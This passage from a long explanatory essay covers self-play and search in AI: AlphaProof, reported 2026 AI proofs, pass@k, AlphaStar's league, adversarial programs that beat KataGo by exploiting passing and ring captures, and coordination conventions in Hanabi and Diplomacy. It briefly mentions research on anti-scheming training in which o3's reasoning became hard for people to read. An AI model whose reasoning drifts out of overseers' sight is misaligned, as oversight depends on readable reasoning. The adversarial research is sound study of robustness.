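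Most of these runs again used two levels of search. A call to a language model is slow and costly, while testing a candidate construction may take a fraction of a second. AlphaEvolve therefore wrote search programs and gave each one a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs tended to make large changes, and later ones made fine adjustments. The method struggled when the score didn't improve gradually on the way to a solution.

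The method doesn't depend on Google's own model. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But people still have to decide what the evaluator should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. The few hours that Georgiev and colleagues report are consistent with this, since their problems mostly came with a precise mathematical goal.

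Georgiev and colleagues combined three systems on one problem, which concerns the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the language model Deep Think derived a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to formal proofs. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) define a position as the state of an unfinished proof in Lean, meaning the known facts and the remaining goals. A move is a tactic, a short command for a proof step, such as splitting the goal "P and Q" into two. Lean either carries out the tactic or rejects it. When no goals are left, a small program called Lean's kernel makes the final check of the whole proof.

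A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Chess has a fixed list of legal moves, but a tactic can be any piece of text, so the search samples tactics from the network, and samples more along promising lines. The search tree branches where several tactics might prove a goal, and only one of them has to work. It also branches where a tactic splits a goal in two, and then the program has to prove both parts, much as a chess player needs an answer to every reply.

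The program loses one point for every tactic it uses. When a goal splits, only the part with the largest loss counts, so if two parts need three and five tactics, the program loses five points rather than eight. If each part needed four, it would lose only four. This encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Unlike AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, AlphaProof started with a lot of human mathematics. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The main stage of training also required problems. In chess, self-play can generate every game from the same starting position, but Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no such position. They used a language model to translate about a million problems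 written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

These translations did not have to be accurate to be useful. If the translator leaves out the word "positive", a true statement may become false, but it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practice disproving. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and its network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

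For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem it has to solve. A language model writes many formal variants of it, including simpler and more general versions. For a statement about all functions of some kind, for example, one variant might consider only straight lines. AlphaProof then runs its usual training on the variants and the target, with Lean checking every attempt. (Some later systems also have a model write its own problems, but without such a target.)

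Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition:

| Method and computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
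| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that the variants often led to solutions that more search alone would not have found. These averages are weak evidence for that, because training on variants (the last row) used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. From the first row to the second, search used 360 times as much computing, and the share of problems solved rose by about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, 500 TPU-days of it would have solved about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, slightly less than training on variants did, though it might have levelled off long before then.

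At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand because a wrong translation, though harmless in training, would matter in an exam. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, the language model Gemini suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them. Each of the three proofs took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

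### Navier–Stokes

The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. Little is public about the training of the models that solved most of the famous problems, but OpenAI has described in some detail how it ran the search that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. The question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 copies of a language model, working at the same time, found the proof. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups.

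OpenAI had some groups of agents work on the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require proving that flows stay smooth, and others on the versions that require disproving it. It also tried easier problems. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction (the Euler equations) in around 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean.

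The separate groups and the exchange of ideas resemble AlphaEvolve's islands. But a partial proof has no score like the number of multiplications, and OpenAI doesn't mention one. Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's search, whereas in OpenAI's account the Lean check came after the agents had found the argument. During the 88 hours, the agents must therefore have relied largely on their own judgment of which approaches were promising. Lean could then confirm that the resulting proof was correct.

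In their search, the agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each if the number of agents stayed at 10,000, and sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

However, a central part of the method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. They combine infinitely many smooth flows, or layers, into one flow that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining step.

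The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were using AI to work on the same problems, had also built on this method. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their approach after hearing about their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort but denies having seen their work. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's, while Bubeck says OpenAI's Euler proof is entirely different. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force.

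In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention self-play or explain how it trained the model. The agents were copies of one model, but they cooperated on a problem that people had set, and OpenAI doesn't say that the model learned from their successes and failures during the run. As described, the run was a search that drew on a lot of human literature and some human guidance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

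Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more direct human guidance. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing the directions and Claude developing arguments. Claude took on more of the work over time.

Alpöge describes some of this in a letter quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The starting point was Stepanov's proof of a similar statement, which uses repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If one can build it so that every solution of an equation is a zero repeated ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions. Finding repeated zeros usually involves differentiation, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and led to a chain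 of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift plays the role of one repetition. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X.

Several separate proof checkers certified the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

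There is no public count of the approaches that failed, so it is unknown how much this result depended on search. Alpöge describes a mathematician and a model working together and doesn't mention self-play. It is also unclear how much the result drew on older ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

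### Pass@k

When a model solves more problems after training with a verifier, it may have learned to find solutions that it could not produce before, or training may have raised the probability of solutions that it could already produce but rarely did. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

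Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k is:

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with a single attempt, but the untrained model is ahead with 100 attempts. Training made one solution common, but the model stopped producing the other.

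In practice $p$ is unknown. Researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base language models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiers, on problems including mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. These results suggest that training mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find, an effect researchers call sharpening.

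Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same kind of test on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which trains by writing programming problems and solving them. Its developers do call this self-play. The study compared the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions with their base models. Again the trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k, but the difference at large k was not statistically significant. The models' word choice also became less varied during training, which may be why extra attempts helped them less.

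Longer training gave a different result. ProRL (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model outperformed the base model over a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, including on some tasks where the base model failed at every k tested. A follow-up, BroRL, found that progress levelled off after a few thousand steps but resumed when the model made hundreds of attempts at each problem. This fits the idea that training can reward a rare solution only after the model has found it.

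### Sharpening or discovery

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't go beyond the base model, because it can't give any probability to solutions outside the model's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. Taken literally, this rules out very little. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so its support contains every proof short enough for it to write. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network moved almost at random and gave every legal move some probability, so its support already contained every game AlphaGo Zero later won. Most people would still say that AlphaGo Zero learned something new.

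The practical limit is how small the probability is. In a standard idealized form of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the probability of a correct answer would rise from one in a billion to about 33%. But this assumes that training considers every possible answer. Real training uses samples, and 1,000 samples would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including the correct answer.

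A model can get round this limit by learning from other problems. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The probability of getting the whole proof right is then about one in 10¹⁵, too low for any realistic number of samples to include it. If practice on shorter proofs raises the chance for each step to 90%, the probability of the whole proof rises to 0.5%, and a few hundred samples should be enough. Because the complete proof was out of reach before, it may be a new plan made of known moves, like the corner trap in noughts and crosses, though one could also call this sharpening, since every step was already common.

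AlphaProof offers some evidence that this happens. After its main training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions could not reach this level even with vastly more search. The comparison differs from a pass@k test because each simulation builds on the ones before, but it similarly tests whether a less-trained model can catch up with more search.

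A high pass@k can also come from luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Chae and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Lean proofs don't have this problem, because a lucky guess would have to get every step right.

Failure is hard to interpret too. If a base model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A different prompt might also raise that rate, as AlphaEvolve's prompts do by including the best programs so far. Pass@k can therefore show that sampling a solution is impractical under particular conditions, but not that the base model could never produce it.

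Pass@k doesn't measure whether a solution is new to people, either. A model may find a well-known proof only after training, or write a new one on its first attempt. For the 2026 results, the evidence of novelty comes from mathematicians, such as Keating, who have compared the proofs with earlier work. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes doesn't compare the system with its base model, so the result doesn't show how much of the system's ability came from reinforcement learning.

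## What play against copies leaves untested

A program that trains against copies of itself gets opponents of the right strength, but they all play much as it does. Even in Go, where the rules correctly determine the winner of every game, a program can keep a weakness because no copy exploits it. In cooperative games, copies can settle on signals that work perfectly between them but that no other partner understands.

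### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose each generation of a rock-paper-scissors program learns to beat the one before. If the first always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each generation wins every game against its predecessor, so a rating based on these games would keep rising, even though the fourth player is identical to the first. Game theorists call a game non-transitive if it has cycles like this, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

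Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, breaks the circle by having each new player learn the best reply to a random pick from all the earlier ones. If the first player plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is also the best reply to an equal mix of the two, so the third player plays it again. The fourth faces one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If ties go to the move that the last player didn't use, the sequence continues with three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. The first 96 players include 31 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors. An opponent who knows these totals, but not which of the 96 they will face, can average only about one more win than loss every 96 games. Any one of the 96 is still easy to beat, so the program has to keep them all and choose at random, or train a network to imitate the mixture.

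The mixture approaches one third of each move. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably reach such an equilibrium, and nobody can exploit a player who follows it. The proofs don't cover real programs, because these train on a limited number of games and find only approximate best replies.

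### Spinning tops and AlphaStar's league

Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's skill, and the width at each height reflects how many strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle, where there are many styles of roughly equal strength, and narrow again near perfect play. In the wide part, a program can keep changing its strategy without improving. But to beat a group of opponents that covers all the styles at its level, it has to play better. The picture also suggests that cycles are not much of a problem for a program close to perfect play.

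*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar trained against such a group, called the league. The main agents, which were the players DeepMind wanted to improve, trained partly against themselves and partly against saved versions of every player in the league. They met difficult opponents more often. One of the rules for choosing opponents gives each a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the probability that the agent beats that opponent. When $p$ is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time turns up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time.

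Other players, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Some trained only against the current main agents and others against the whole league. An exploiter needed only a trick that worked, even if it was useless against everyone else. The league saved a copy of it, and the main agents had to keep beating that copy. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked human players. Some of the variety came from human games, which every player started by imitating, rather than from the league.

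*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the opponent and the environment together, because a weakness may appear only with a particular combination of the two.

### Equilibria that are stable but poor

A program can also stop improving without cycling through the same strategies. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, describe self-play as a game between a teacher, who looks for weaknesses, and a student, who wants to avoid correction. When one program plays both roles, the student can do well by keeping to a narrow range of familiar games in which the teacher finds nothing to correct. In chess it might aim for draws, and in a game without draws the two sides could take turns losing on purpose with bad early moves. Pollack and Blair call these arrangements mediocre stable states.

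In noughts and crosses, for example, two copies might always open in the centre, reply in a corner and draw. Neither would gain from a small change or learn how to answer an opening on a side square.

Pollack and Blair suspected that backgammon itself prevented this, and that TD-Gammon owed its success more to the game than to its learning method. To test the idea, they used a much cruder method. Their network had 3,980 weights, all initially zero. In each generation, a challenger with slightly altered weights played the current champion in pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the sides reversed. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences.

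They also tried judging the champion and the challenger by their games against a third player that never changed. A weak one led to quick improvement at first but little after that, while a strong one was too hard to beat at the start. Using the champion itself as the third player worked better than either.

The dice keep the players from settling into familiar games, and they also make it hard to lose on purpose. While the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. An early mistake therefore didn't give the opponent an easy win, and the player could still learn something from almost every position.

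The crude method's success supports the idea that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play. But Pollack and Blair didn't try the same method on a game without dice, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have got stuck in a mediocre stable state there. Even with dice, only one of ten repeat runs with the original settings produced a competitive player. All ten did after they changed the rule for when challengers had to win by a larger margin.

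### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it trains with a loop much like AlphaZero's. It should be near the tip of the spinning top. Wang and colleagues tested this by training an adversary program solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, but the training otherwise resembled AlphaZero's. Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network for this but didn't need to see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so they began with early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they gave KataGo more search.

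The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, any stones left on the board count. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost because the stones cancelled most of its territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. In a sample of these games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them.

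Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary used a different method.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a small group and plays so that KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary made 600 visits (search simulations) per move:

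| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the restriction on passing, and the last two are for the ordinary version. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

KataGo improves with more search, but slowly. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from lost games that it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time. Presumably the network misjudged the ring in most of the later positions too.

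The adversary is bad at Go, although it beats KataGo, which is stronger than any professional. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows that the researcher Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat one version of the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. KataGo beats the novice, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

### A person using the same method

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. At 100,000 visits per move, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program.

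These wins show that the ring is a strategy a person can understand and repeat, not a fragile sequence of moves that works against only one network. Without any extra training, the adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won far more often against KataGo, but since it loses to novices, it would be expected to win no games against either program.

KataGo had perfect feedback about who won, but its self-play games didn't cover some kinds of positions well, probably because copies of KataGo seldom build large rings and try to capture them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post on KataGo's development, had already listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman Go programs.

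### What defensive training achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

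Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. For each one they trained new adversaries:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

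All four attacks in the table use rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the rings. The developer added positions from this attack and the 65% attack to the training in February 2024, but another adversary still won more than half its games against the May version.

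In the nine-round defence, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo, and so on. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had already faced, but the next one usually found another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one didn't carry over well to the next.

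The defence did make attacks harder. A separate adversary, which had not played against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find a way to produce them with less computing. They also suggest methods that train a population of players or aim more directly for an equilibrium. One of these, DeepNash, reached a high level at the board game Stratego.

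### Is self-play to blame?

KataGo's older networks are convolutional, so they combine information from small neighbourhoods to evaluate the whole board. Because a ring can cover much of the board, this design was an obvious possible cause of the losses to rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can influence every other directly. It reached the level of top professionals but still lost to rings, and they named self-play as the likely remaining cause. A program whose only opponent matches its strength and judges positions the same way may get stuck with a faulty rule for deciding which groups are safe.

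A later experiment complicates this explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, used a million human games, without self-play, to train a convolutional network and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against the first and 24% against the second. A network can evidently have this blind spot without self-play, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games too. The network's design also seems to matter. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first defence also looked successful until it faced a newly trained adversary.

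### KataGo in 2026

According to KataGo's public training log, its self-play began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. The project rates each network in games against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of them are KataGo networks. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the transformers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to rings, so the change of design alone is not a good reason to think the problem is gone.

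In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial, which doesn't sound like a ring attack. He started that game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, so the result is weak evidence of how they would compare on even terms.

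Shin said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may explain this too. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so the search rates a trap as worthless if it would work against a person but not against KataGo.

### Conventions that the rules leave open

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that had reached an equilibrium would not need to know how its opponent plays, since no opponent could do better against it than a perfect player would. There is no such guarantee in a cooperative game, because a good move can become a bad one if the partner misunderstands it.

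Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Copies trained together will learn one or the other by chance and will never crash into each other. But in any given country, half of such programs would be dangerous because they had learned the wrong side. The program can't work out which side people keep to from the rules of the road game, so somebody has to observe how people drive.

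### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a few shared hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings. Among people, a hint about a single card often means that the card is safe to play.

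Copies can invent much stranger codes. A hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card", whatever its colour, in one training run and "discard your oldest" in another. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the effect by training players separately with the same method and then pairing them up. Players averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner from their own training, but only 2.52 with a partner from another run, a test called cross-play. A few misunderstandings can ruin a game, because a team scores nothing after three wrong plays.

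Their remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of the game. Exchanging red and blue everywhere leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, and the five colours allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such relabellings. Other-play looks for the policy that does best with a copy whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,[\,J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\,]$$

Here $J$ is the team's average score, $\phi$ is a random relabelling, and $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy with its labels changed. A code that gives red a special meaning now fails, because the partner may attach that meaning to blue, while a code that works the same way for every colour still works.

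Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Copies learn to pull one particular lever worth 1, but two separately trained players would match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play treats the nine levers as interchangeable and chooses the tenth, which a separately trained partner can also find.

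In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed the score with the usual partner. Training the network to also predict facts about its own hidden cards raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty people then averaged 15.75 points with the improved program and 9.15 with one trained by ordinary self-play.

Even the improved program did much worse with people than with separately trained partners that had all learned by the same method. Someone also has to specify which labels are interchangeable. Other-play can't help the two drivers, because left and right are mirror images and neither stands out as the tenth lever did, so if the labels are shuffled, every policy has a 50% chance of a crash.

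### Overcooked with human partners

In a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by making and serving soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that cooks trained by self-play did very well together and much worse with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two copies might always walk clockwise, but a person paired with one of them might walk the other way and block it.

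Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and trained a new cook with this imitation as its partner. On average, the new cook did better with real people than the self-play cooks did. The imitation was far from perfect, but it shared some of people's mistakes and habits.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no recordings of human play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained many pairs of cooks by self-play from different random starting points, and saved versions from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new cook then learned to work with all of them, including the incompetent ones. People scored more points with this cook than with one trained on an imitation of human play, and they preferred it as a partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues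 (2025) trained cooks that worked well with people by varying the kitchens instead of the partners.

These results are the best evidence that self-play can prepare a program for strangers. But the program learns to watch its partner and adapt, so it finds out which way a particular person will walk only once that person starts to play. This works in a kitchen, where the program can see its partner's movements and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. It would work less well for the drivers, who may not get a second try.

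### Negotiation and Diplomacy

Language is itself a set of conventions. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, and the two had to agree on a division by exchanging messages. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised to get better deals.

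When both programs kept learning during this practice, their messages drifted away from human English. The reward depended only on the deal, so words could lose their usual meanings as long as the other program responded usefully. Lewis and colleagues therefore trained only one program and kept the other fixed as an imitation of a human negotiator. The fixed program could respond sensibly only to language like that in the original dialogues.

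In Diplomacy, conventions affect play even without messages, because players have to guess whom the others will attack and support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program without human data. It was extremely strong in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, it scored less than an equal share when it played alone among six programs based on human data. One of those programs scored even lower among six copies of the self-trained program. Both kinds of program had learned workable ways to play, but the two ways were incompatible.

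Diplodocus, the program that liked to build up Germany's navy, combines self-play with a network that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe its rule for choosing an action in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitating network gives to action $a$, $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the program keeps to human play. The same formula applies when a language model is trained with a penalty for leaving its base model, except that here human play replaces the base model. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and people choose some action 1% of the time. If the action's estimated value is 0.2 higher than the alternative's, its probability rises to only about 7%, but if the difference is 0.5, it rises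 to 60%. The program can therefore depart from human habits, but only when it expects a large gain.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) could also send messages, using a language model trained on conversations between human players. In 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average. The program trained without human data had found a different way to play, though neither result shows that human data is necessary for playing well against people.

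### Language models as partners

A language model learns many human conventions from text before self-play begins. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had a modern model play the negotiation game of Lewis and colleagues against itself, then trained it to imitate the more successful dialogues. Its scores with a copy rose by a factor of 14 to 17, and its scores with people by a factor of 2.5 to 6. Much of what the model learned was also useful with people, but the gain with a copy greatly overstated the gain with them.

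Agashe and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Coordination*, found that language models could work with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked without training on the game. The models had more trouble in Hanabi, where a player has to reason about what a partner knows and intends. Shared human conventions probably help in both games, but Hanabi players also need a shared understanding of what hints mean, which models may not get from ordinary text.

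Copies of a language model can create new conventions without further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired copies and asked each to choose a name from a list. Both scored if they chose the same name, and each copy could see only its own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when a single copy showed no preference for them at the start. The rules favoured none of the names, so a newcomer would have to observe the group to learn its choice.

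A model's written reasoning can drift in a similar way when its main reader is the model itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned with words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard for people to interpret. This case has no second player, and the cause is uncertain, but a reward for correct answers alone wouldn't keep the words readable, just as a reward for good deals didn't.

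Researchers still need people, or a good substitute, to test whether a program works with people. Dizdarević and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial Hanabi partners from a large collection of human games. They let other researchers test programs with these partners but didn't release the partners. A program that could practise with them without limit might learn their particular habits, and a high score would then not show that it could play with people.

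## Search against learned models and imperfect checkers

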